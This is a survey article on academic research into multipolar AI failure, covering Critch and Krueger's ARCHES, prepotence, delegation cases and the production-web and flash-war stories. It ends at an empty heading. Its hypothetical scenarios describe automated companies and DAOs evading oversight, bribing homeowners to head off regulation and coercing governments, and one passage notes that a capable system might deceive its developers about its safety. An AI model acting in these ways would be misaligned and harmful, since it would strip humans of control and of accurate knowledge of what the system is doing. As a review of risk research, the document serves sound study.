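# Academic work on multipolar failure and taxonomies of societal-scale AI risk

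## What multipolar failure means and who has studied it

Multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many actors using artificial intelligence (AI) produce together, with none of them primarily responsible. Companies, states and individuals run large numbers of AI systems, each system does more or less what its owner asked, and their combined activity leads to a result that nobody chose or can undo. The term comes from research on AI risk, where the more familiar worry is that one very capable system escapes its makers and seizes power, but multipolar failure can happen without such an escape.

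Small cases of unplanned interaction between programs have already occurred. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander mentions two bidding algorithms that accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was more serious. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) attribute it to the trading algorithms of competing firms. They warn that if AI expands what such programs can do, their unexpected interactions could become more harmful and harder to foresee.

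Andrew Critch, the mathematician who co-wrote ARCHES, wrote the best-known account of multipolar failure, a 2021 essay titled *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells several stories in which humanity dies out although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Critch regards a runaway AI system and the gradual surrender of control as separate routes to extinction. When he later estimated their probabilities, his figure for extinction through automated industry covered only cases where humanity had not already lost control of an early AI system, so that he could add the two figures.

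### The basic terms

Critch uses "multipolar scenario" to mean a future with several AI-enabled superpowers, and "unipolar scenario" to mean a future with one. These powers may be states, firms or AI systems. Neither term implies a good or bad outcome or a particular speed, and Critch's essay includes both slow and fast multipolar stories.

The principal of an AI system is the person or institution on whose behalf it acts, as a house seller is the principal of an estate agent. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave well according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Single/single alignment is the narrowest version, with one system and one principal. For example, a navigation app has single/single alignment on a particular trip if it takes a driver home by the quickest road, as she asked.

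An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose the navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet residential street. The app is serving every one of its users, but residents who never installed it get the noise. Much of the argument about multipolar failure starts from this difference between serving each principal and serving everyone.

In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource ruin it because each keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the loss. If ten boat owners share a fishery, an extra ton of fish might earn one owner $1,000 today but reduce the value of future catches by $3,000, spread evenly over all ten. That owner gains $1,000 and loses only $300, so he takes the fish. When all ten owners do the same, each gains $1,000 and loses $3,000.

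Structural risk comes from the situation actors are in, such as rivalry or distrust, more than from an accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because discussions of accidents and misuse tend to cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They ask what would happen if one person behaved differently. If the danger would stay about the same, the explanation lies in the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their main historical example is a reading of the First World War that scholars still dispute. On that reading, Europe's railways ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking schedules meant that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn largely defensive decisions into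 a general war.

Structural causes can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. After Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

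Structural risk is hard to define precisely, since almost any accident has some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) says the label could be reserved for risks in which such causes are especially important, but concedes that the boundary would then be vague. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a plainer explanation in a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by ARCHES co-author David Krueger. He observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Shah's sense is close to multipolar failure, but a structural risk can involve just two rivals, and the harm can fall far short of catastrophe.

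An existential risk threatens human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Writers on multipolar failure differ on which losses they consider. Critch and Krueger confine ARCHES to extinction because it is fairly concrete and people readily agree that it matters. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost all influence would therefore be a catastrophe by their definition but outside the scope of ARCHES.

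### Precursors

The oldest source for the idea is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which studies technologies whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them. Perrow called this lack of slack tight coupling. A train timetable with two-minute connections is tightly coupled, because one late train delays many others before anyone can step in. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger infer that if AI turns the whole world into one tightly coupled complex system, people should expect catastrophic failures by default. As a counterpoint, they cite research on highly reliable organizations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident. They do not settle which precedent fits AI better.

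Alexander's "ascended economy" is an economy that has gradually left human control. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent uses the car to drive a child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots, and each replacement increases profit. An automated fund buys the shares. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without serving any human purpose.

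Alexander himself raised the main objection, which is that every firm should ultimately depend on human demand, however long the chain, because the first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. He saw two ways around this. A closed loop could form by accident, as when a steel company takes payment in mining robots and a robot company takes payment in steel. Or each of a hundred layers of firms could serve the next slightly wrongly, until the last layer has little to do with what anyone wants. He did not know whether a whole economy could behave like this, and he expected superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before such an economy had time to develop.

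*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought the subject closer to computer science. It classifies failures that can arise among several AI systems even when no designer intends them to conflict, and says AI safety researchers had paid these failures too little attention. It still accepts as valid the arguments that a singleton, a single AI system in control of everything, is the more important source of existential risk. Critch later made a stronger claim for the importance of multipolar dangers.

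### People and institutions

Much of the work since 2020 has come from people at or near the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI announced its launch in August 2016 (*UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*). Its director is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. According to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, he co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which over 1,500 universities use.

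Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and worked in algorithmic stock trading before he turned to AI risk. He worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021. He now runs a company, Encultured AI, which does business as HealthcareAgents, and according to his own profiles, he works at CHAI about one day a week.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept of the robust agent-agnostic process, was a doctoral student in machine ethics and epistemology at CHAI from 2015 to 2021. He has since founded Hortus AI, which he heads. Its stated mission is to let local communities adopt AI on their own terms, according to New America's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*. Gilbert, who is interested in political economy, argued in an online comment (as tkgilbert) that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, explains multipolar failure better than the choices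 of particular firms do. He thought such failure was most likely to arise from market failures that may call for new antitrust enforcement.

David Krueger links the Berkeley group to a later one. He was at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, when ARCHES came out, and then became an assistant professor at Cambridge, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila, and Mila's *David Scott Krueger* also lists an affiliation with CHAI. He is also chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that addresses the public about AI risk, according to Manifund's *David Krueger*. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Duvenaud, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any takeover.

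The Cooperative AI group has different roots. Critch complained in 2021 that there was almost no overlap between researchers who thought technically about existential risk and those who thought technically about group processes. He welcomed one exception, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Allan Dafoe wrote with DeepMind specialists in multi-agent reinforcement learning. That field studies several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperative AI, later published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

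The main dates are these:

- 2020: Critch and Krueger publish ARCHES, which moves from one person delegating to one AI system to many people delegating to many systems. CHAI's notice of the report (2020) has the date 30 May. Dafoe and his co-authors follow with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.
- 2021: Critch's essay introduces robust agent-agnostic processes and the production web, a hypothetical network of automated companies.
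- 2023: Critch and Russell publish TASRA, a taxonomy that sorts societal-scale risks by who is accountable for them.
- 2025: *Gradual Disempowerment* appears in January and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also publish their argument as a position paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In August, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives gradual loss of control a place in a general scheme of AI catastrophes.
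- 2026: *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios in August. In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines how separate failures might combine.

### Kinds of evidence

No multipolar catastrophe has happened, so researchers have had to argue from indirect evidence of several kinds.

Concepts influence which questions people ask. For example, someone familiar with structural risk will ask about the pressure on Uber's engineers as well as the car's sensors. But having a concept is not evidence that anything dangerous fits it, or of how often that happens.

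A story can show that a chain of events is coherent and that no step in it requires malice or a broken machine. Its detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Critch responds by retelling one story with different actors taking the steps, so that his argument depends on the tendency the versions have in common rather than on one sequence of events. Retelling does not help with an assumption that every version shares. *Why do we need social singularity?* finds that the gradual scenarios it surveys share the assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while humans lose power.

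An exhaustive taxonomy, in which every possible case falls into at least one category, can guarantee that its makers haven't missed a branch, but it doesn't show how likely each branch is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for instance, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. This classification shows a regulator where to look, but not whether the risk is large or negligible.

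Once a theorem about interacting programs has been proved, the only remaining dispute is whether real systems meet its assumptions. Formal models are less rigorous but apply to more situations. They show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, and at what values it stops doing so. In the fishery above, an owner with only one rival would bear $1,500 of the loss and so would leave the extra fish in the sea. The number of boats can't be derived from the model, so someone has to count them.

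Experiments with groups of AI agents can isolate a cause, because the researcher can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. But a few dozen agents trading for play money in a simulation may behave differently from millions that manage real firms subject to the law, and the models tested soon become obsolete.

Observing deployed systems avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but researchers cannot control the conditions. For example, nobody can rerun the afternoon of the flash crash without the algorithms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that hacking, market crashes, military blunders and infrastructure breakdowns also happen without advanced AI, so an analyst of any such incident has to show whether AI makes these events more frequent, larger, faster or harder to control in that particular setting. Some interactions between failures do not make matters worse, because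 they allow institutions to absorb or contain the damage.

Surveys measure what experts believe, so they are useful when better evidence is missing but can't replace it. ARCHES cites a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers with recent conference papers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asian respondents expected this in 30 years and North American respondents in 74.

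## Delegation from many people to many AI systems: the 2020 ARCHES report

*ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys AI research that might help humanity survive and introduces the concept of prepotence. Critch and Krueger wrote it for AI researchers and did not try to prove that extinction is likely. Critch explained why later that year in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He wanted people to spend a hundred pages treating the danger as real, whether they put its probability at 1 percent or 30 percent. Earlier technical agendas had let them avoid this. For example, someone who finds the idea of extinction ridiculous can still read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as a guide to building robots that don't knock over vases.

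ARCHES contains definitions, a classification of disasters and arguments that connect them, but no experiments or models of its own. Work of this kind can separate dangers that people had treated as one, or show that an argument for concern holds without an assumption that had seemed necessary, but it can't show how likely any of the dangers is.

### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if humans could not then stop or reverse the change even if every living person agreed to do so. Steering the change in a different direction does not count as stopping it.

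In the interview, Critch imagined a door-to-door AI salesman offering solar panels so cheaply that the world gives up fossil fuels. This would change geopolitics, but the salesman is not prepotent, because people could still stop the salesman by refusing to answer the door. Electricity comes closer, as Critch thought humanity could probably abandon it, but with great difficulty. He considered this sort of dependence a major way for AI to become unstoppable.

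A system can be prepotent without being superintelligent, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough for prepotence. A system that surpassed the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers could expand its own industry until people could not contend with it. Machines that copied themselves could use up the Earth's resources before anyone could respond. A very persuasive system could talk governments into giving up control. The first ability is close to superintelligence, but self-copying can be deadly without it, as when a virus kills a far more intelligent host by getting past its immune system.

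Critch and Krueger call prepotence a weaker property than human-level AI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It does require less ability, but a program with human-level intelligence is not prepotent if it runs on one computer that its owner can unplug. Prepotence also depends on how widely people have deployed a system, how much they rely on it and how well they can act together.

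ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same maker. An economy of competing machines can therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it is. This makes prepotence a useful concept for studying multipolar failure.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its effects, and they expect most prepotent systems to be misaligned unless people work hard to make them safe. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. A large, unstoppable change to the Earth would probably remove something people need, just as a planet picked at random would probably be uninhabitable.

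The comparison with an arbitrary planet is the weak point of the argument, because nobody will deploy an arbitrary system. Developers choose among designs and reject those that visibly harm people, so the share of possible worlds that would kill humans does not give the probability of ending up in one. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the risk depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they leave its size open. In the interview, Critch concluded that nobody should build prepotent AI.

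### How a deadly system might come about

Critch and Krueger classify the possible routes to a misaligned prepotent system by asking a series of questions about its developers:

- **Uncoordinated development (type 1a):** Did no single team have primary responsibility for developing it?
- **Unrecognized prepotence (type 1b):** If one team did, did that team fail to see that the system would be prepotent?
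- **Unrecognized misalignment (type 1c):** If the team saw this, did it fail to see that humanity could not survive the system?
- **Involuntary deployment (type 1d):** If the team knew both things, did the system get out against its wishes, for example through an accident or a theft?
- **Voluntary deployment (type 1e):** Otherwise, the team let it out on purpose, perhaps from malice, indifference or confusion.

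Every case falls under one of these headings, since each question covers the cases the previous ones left over. The order of the questions affects the size of each category. For example, if five teams jointly produce a deadly system and all five misjudge it, the case belongs to type 1a, because the question about responsibility comes before the questions about mistakes.

In an example of type 1a, one group deploys a system that manages machine learning projects online but lacks a key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and nobody had the job of checking the combination. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that most of the likeliest risks were of this type, and that he didn't know how to solve them.

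A second tier of risks consists of social conditions that make these events more likely. Critch and Krueger list four, without claiming the list is complete. The first two are development races (type 2a) and economic displacement (type 2b). People might also lose physical and mental abilities by relying on AI, and alarmism, party politics and secrecy might prevent them from discussing extinction sensibly.

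In a development race, two teams each seek wealth or power by building the better system. Both may understand the danger and still divert effort from safety to get ahead. Haste makes them more likely to misjudge what they have built and to guard it badly. A military team that is losing might release its system deliberately. A race can therefore increase all five types of risk in the first tier.

Economic displacement begins with ordinary unemployment, which Critch and Krueger do not consider a threat to survival. The danger comes later, after idealistic owners set up companies that run themselves to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Similar companies then take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, so automated firms can supply one another with raw materials. If a group of these firms can maintain and expand itself without people, humans can no longer influence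 it by refusing to trade. Its waste or use of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable, unless the leading firms agreed to protect people for reasons unrelated to economic output. No one in particular would have deployed this economy, so type 2b leads back to type 1a. Critch expanded the scenario into the production web in 2021.

ARCHES does not give enough support for the claim that people would lose control of the machine economy once they had nothing to trade with it. A government can close a company by law or by force without having anything to sell to it. To be unstoppable, the machine economy would have to weaken governments as well as workers.

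### Four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand tasks to the systems. They distinguish four cases by whether one or many people delegate to one or many systems, always listing the people first. In each case, people need to be capable of comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means telling the system what to do. Control means keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail.

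Suppose an architect called Maya has an AI assistant that answers her email, arranges her meetings and pays her bills. This is single/single delegation. Before she gives the assistant access to her bank account, she needs to know what it would do with a suspicious invoice. She has to make clear to it that "keep Fridays free" does not apply to her biggest client. If the assistant starts behaving strangely, she must be able to cut off its access to the account.

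In single/multi delegation, Maya has separate assistants for her calendar, travel and budget. The calendar assistant moves a meeting, the travel assistant rebooks her flight at a higher fare, and the budget assistant cancels the new ticket. Each has followed its instructions, so to find out what went wrong, Maya has to understand the messages they send one another. Stopping several assistants is also harder than stopping one. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital can safely let one doctor take a sick day, but not all of its doctors at once. But if Maya switches off only the budget assistant, the other two will go on spending.

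Now suppose Maya takes on two partners and the three share one assistant, which makes this multi/single delegation. One partner wants to grow quickly and another wants to avoid debt, so telling the assistant to do what the firm wants does not settle which contracts to accept. The partners may want to discuss replacing the assistant without letting it read the conversation. They must also decide whether any one of them can shut it down or all three must agree. Critch and Krueger think either rule could suit some systems. They count a well-organized institution as a single person, so a firm whose partners always agreed would still be in the single/single case. They leave open how much agreement an institution needs to count as one person.

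In an example of multi/multi delegation, every architect in a city might have AI assistants that compete for the same builders. Each assistant learns to protect its client by booking four builders and canceling three of them later. The builders' calendars fill with bookings that nobody intends to keep, and every project runs late. An architect who told her assistant to stop would fall further behind. Each architect can understand, instruct and switch off her own assistants, but nobody can do this for the market as a whole.

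This case shows why Critch and Krueger prefer to speak of delegation. They find it unclear whether calling a set of AI systems "aligned" means that each one serves its own client or that their combined effect is good for everyone. The architects' assistants are aligned only in the first sense.

### The multiplicity thesis and externalities

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis holds that a world with one user and one powerful AI system would probably not last. Outsiders will want a share of control over the system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while rival laboratories will try to reproduce the system. Single/single delegation can therefore become multi/multi delegation soon after someone makes it work.

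The thesis is about incentives, so it leaves open the possibility that the first owner could use the system to stop anyone else from building one. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this plan was logically valid but politically crazy. He thought that people who announce they will take over the world to save it alienate everyone they need to work with, and that institutions that expect a single winner will race to be that winner.

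Having many systems need not lead to disaster. As grounds for optimism, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As grounds for concern, they cite the 2010 flash crash and the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas. They argue only that people should study multi/multi delegation before they urgently need the answers, and do not predict which precedent AI will follow.

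Critch went further in the interview, saying that existential risk was "most likely to obtain through externalities". He expected companies to solve most single/single problems because customers will not buy a system that ignores what they want. But companies have no such incentive to prevent a coordination failure between three industries or companies that is nobody's fault. He compared this to a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody checked the insurance. The patient, the doctor and the office staff could all have checked, and none of them wanted this to happen.

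His argument requires companies to actually solve the single/single case, and ARCHES gives reasons to doubt that they will. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones, and a capable system might deceive its developers about whether it is safe. Customers can reward only the good behavior they can see, so the market won't correct a fault that stays hidden until a system is very powerful, even with one developer and one user.

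### Assessing research directions

Critch and Krueger sort 29 research directions by delegation case and by which of the three human capacities they would strengthen. Twelve directions concern single/single delegation, eight single/multi, five multi/single and only four multi/multi. They describe problems that arise when one person controls several systems, but leave it to others to find concrete projects.

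Critch and Krueger discuss each direction in a similar way. For example, one direction would develop criteria for deciding which AI developers need outside oversight. They compare this to regulations that apply only to farms above a certain size. They say it could reduce extinction risk because governments that disagree about regulation might still agree to oversee anyone capable of building prepotent AI. They suggest that researchers begin by measuring how computing power translates into winning games. They also consider how the work could backfire, since developers might keep their computing power just below the threshold for oversight, as drivers stay close to the speed limit, and malicious groups would learn from a published threshold how much to obtain.

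ARCHES does not score the research directions or say which should come first, but it warns that research and deployment can have opposite effects. Studying one assistant helps a researcher understand many assistants, but a company that sells a good assistant to a million customers immediately creates a multi/multi situation, whether or not anyone has studied such situations.

Critch published his own ranking of ten established fields in a blog post in November 2020. He scored each field out of ten for how much it helps to prevent extinction or something equally bad, and for how neglected it was. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table orders the fields by how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. "Zero" means that the field mostly studies AI systems without people.

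| Field and its subject | Delegation case | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability (making AI and its developers answerable) | multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization (preventing unintended harm) | single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
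| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (understanding how AI systems work) | single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness (reliability in unfamiliar conditions) | zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (finding out what people want) | single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |

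Critch gave robustness and preference learning the lowest marks for helpfulness because companies need them to sell products and will pay for them anyway. He took the same view of alignment research in general. Better alignment would let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. Although he expected agent foundations to remain the most neglected field, he gave it only 3 for helpfulness because people could also use its results to do harm.

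He favored research that prepares for future regulation. If nobody knows how to make an AI system fair, a company can say that a law requiring fairness is unreasonable. That argument is harder to make once researchers have published a method. One commenter, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that regulators had to wait for such research. Regulators already require makers of medical devices to document how they develop and test their products, and can keep a device off the market. The commenter thought governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any new technology.

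### The objection from default solutions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the ranking in the comments. He first questioned whether better alignment and robustness would only speed up releases. Critch had roughly assumed that a company releases any system that reaches a fixed level of reliability, such as 99 percent. A research advance might then move the release from 2030 to 2028, but the released system would be no more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, so they release more reliable systems when reliability becomes easier to achieve.

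Christiano also argued that once researchers solve single/single alignment, the multi/multi case has obvious default approaches. Existing institutions would use AI themselves and coordinate most of what AI systems do. Loyal AI systems could help people understand their society and negotiate agreements. In the architects' case, a trade association could introduce a cancellation fee, and its members' assistants could draft the rule. He agreed that many problems would remain, but he thought the best response was to improve institutions directly or to make AI better at tasks that help people govern themselves. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to reform institutions.

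Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier, and might bring on a disaster sooner. An AI system also has to fit into the society around it. Other people must be able to see what it is doing and that it is beneficial and fair, or they will fight over it. On this view, an architect's assistant should show other firms which of its bookings are real. Critch wanted developers to build these features in, rather than hope that the systems would add them on realizing that their users needed them. He thought the features were necessary to get existential risk below about 3 percent or 1 percent.

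Christiano suspected that he and Critch disagreed mainly about the size of different risks, and said an argument about their relative size was most likely to change his mind. Critch answered that the largest share of the probability he gave to existential failure came from problems other than misalignment between individual systems and their users or creators. The concepts in ARCHES help state this belief clearly but provide no evidence for the size of that share. Critch referred to the stories in his 2021 essay to illustrate how loyal systems could still lead to disaster.

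## Stories of a world run by automated companies, and the idea of robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. A little over four months earlier, his ranking of research fields had urged researchers to study situations with many people and many AI systems, but it had not described how such a situation could end in extinction. The new post describes how this could happen in several short scenarios. It focuses on problems rather than solutions. Critch believed the problems were tractable but did not try to prove it, because a danger can be real before anyone knows how to stop it.

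### A group walking to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process among many agents that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The process is robust in that it recovers when someone interferes with one of its members.

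Agent-agnosticism is a separate property from robustness, and means that it hardly matters which agents fill the roles in a process. A group travelling together, for example, needs someone to lead. Whoever is at the front tends to choose the route and those at the back tend to follow, even as people change places along the way.

A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. When a school closes for snow and each parent phones the next one on a list, the process is agent-agnostic because any parent could take any place on the list, but it isn't robust because the chain breaks if one parent doesn't pick up. A famous singer's tour is robust enough to survive a late flight or the loss of a drummer, but it isn't agent-agnostic because nobody else can take the singer's part.

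In Critch's example, someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. He suspected that the same holds for some dangerous processes involving AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. The example shows only that changing the group can be easier than changing one member. Unlike friends on a walk, who can quickly agree on a new plan, thousands of competing firms have no shared plan to change and may never all talk to one another.

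Critch preferred not to call a RAAP an agent because he thought this would confuse readers, but he gave an informal definition for those who want to treat it as one. An agent R is a RAAP running on agents A₁ to Aₙ if it meets two conditions. The boundary between R and its surroundings must cut across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and R must tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. A law firm fits this definition. Its boundary cuts across those of its lawyers, because it includes their working hours but not their time off, and it keeps functioning when one of them resigns.

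### The production web

Critch's main story is the production web, which he and Russell reused in their 2023 taxonomy. In the first version, 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build management assistant software, which analyzes a company's cash flow, working methods and personal relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind, so they face growing pressure to automate.

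The most automated companies work faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few starter 3D printers. The group no longer needs anything from other companies. One of its members develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the group have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

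Each company roughly maximizes production in its own industry. Its real objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the boom. People enjoy an abundance of very cheap goods.

Oversight fails at several points. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, under which a company's conduct is judged by whether it harms consumers. That harm is hard to prove when the companies sell people so much for so little.

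Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are too widespread, well defended and essential to daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer have to appease people, so less and less of their activity benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

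### Changing who does what

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. The first products are coding assistants, which write programs from engineers' plain-language instructions and replace engineers at various levels, including some chief technology officers. Companies still have to make deals, so some use the coding assistants to build negotiating software. A company in the web later automates management by developing an assistant that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The rest of the story is the same as in 1a.

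In version 1c, some banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and the companies move their accounts to these banks. Governments also do more than in 1a, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or decline in importance. When citizens later ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to achieve one without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

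This version partly fills a gap in ARCHES, which did not explain why a government couldn't close the automated companies. In 1c, governments can't act early because their countries are rivals, and later they can't because they depend on the companies. This explanation works only if no country or group of countries is large enough to keep its rules without losing its importance, but the United States, China and the European Union might each be too big a market for the companies to abandon.

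Version 1d is much faster and takes about two years. Its main actors are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which in this story are programs that make deals on their own and collect payment through contracts that computers enforce. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software to encourage its use. Developers use the software to build DAOs that search the web for profitable business relationships, arrange them by email and take a cut. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can work out private information and very reliably predict human institutions, including the stock market. One DAO secretly runs news sites that leak true facts about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 DAOs have agreements with almost every major company.

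In the second half of the first year, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of major real estate companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses. At first, about 100,000 carpenters build 10,000 houses a day with the help of robots. By the end of the year, robots have replaced the carpenters and build 100,000 a day. The DAO gives cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to homeowners whose property has lost value, so that they won't press for regulation. Some officials are worried, but DAOs seem to be doing good, so governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

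In the second year a DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, in some cases by sending armed drones to visit its leaders. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each factory produces five others a day until its resources run out. Without shortages, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. This stage lasts for months in the story, so shortages must hold the factories back for most of it. The ending is the same as in the other versions.

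Critch accepted that a single AI system could also cover the planet with factories, but thought this might be more likely with many competitors, because competition favors whoever produces fastest. Story 1d is a weaker example of a disaster without a culprit than 1a, where nobody has to threaten anyone. In 1d, one can blame the DAO that ran the secret news sites and whoever sent the drones.

### The flash war

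In the flash war story, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, each country sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, each country has a team of people watch its system's output, with public orders to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one team, which follows its orders, and the war again kills everyone.

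The outcome is the same whether machines or people decide to fire. In both versions, each side deters major threats with major threats. Critch did not object to calling these wars accidents, and he agreed that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a false alarm is deadly here only because each side has promised to annihilate the other. Halving the number of false alarms would roughly halve the danger they pose, while an agreement to wait for confirmation before retaliating could remove most of it.

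The second version of the flash war assumes that the human team follows instructions as reliably as the machine, and the process is agent-agnostic only if that is true. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and did not report an attack. His decision suggests that who carries out a step can matter a great deal, at least when that person has a few minutes to think and is willing to depart from procedure.

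Critch thought that a slow war would give people more chances to make peace, so a fast one might be more likely to cause extinction. A slow war could still cause extinction if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots to hunt the other's citizens. He also wrote fast stories because machines make more of the decisions in them. Computer scientists can therefore specify the events more fully and then study what changes when people carry out some of the steps more slowly.

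### What keeps such a process going

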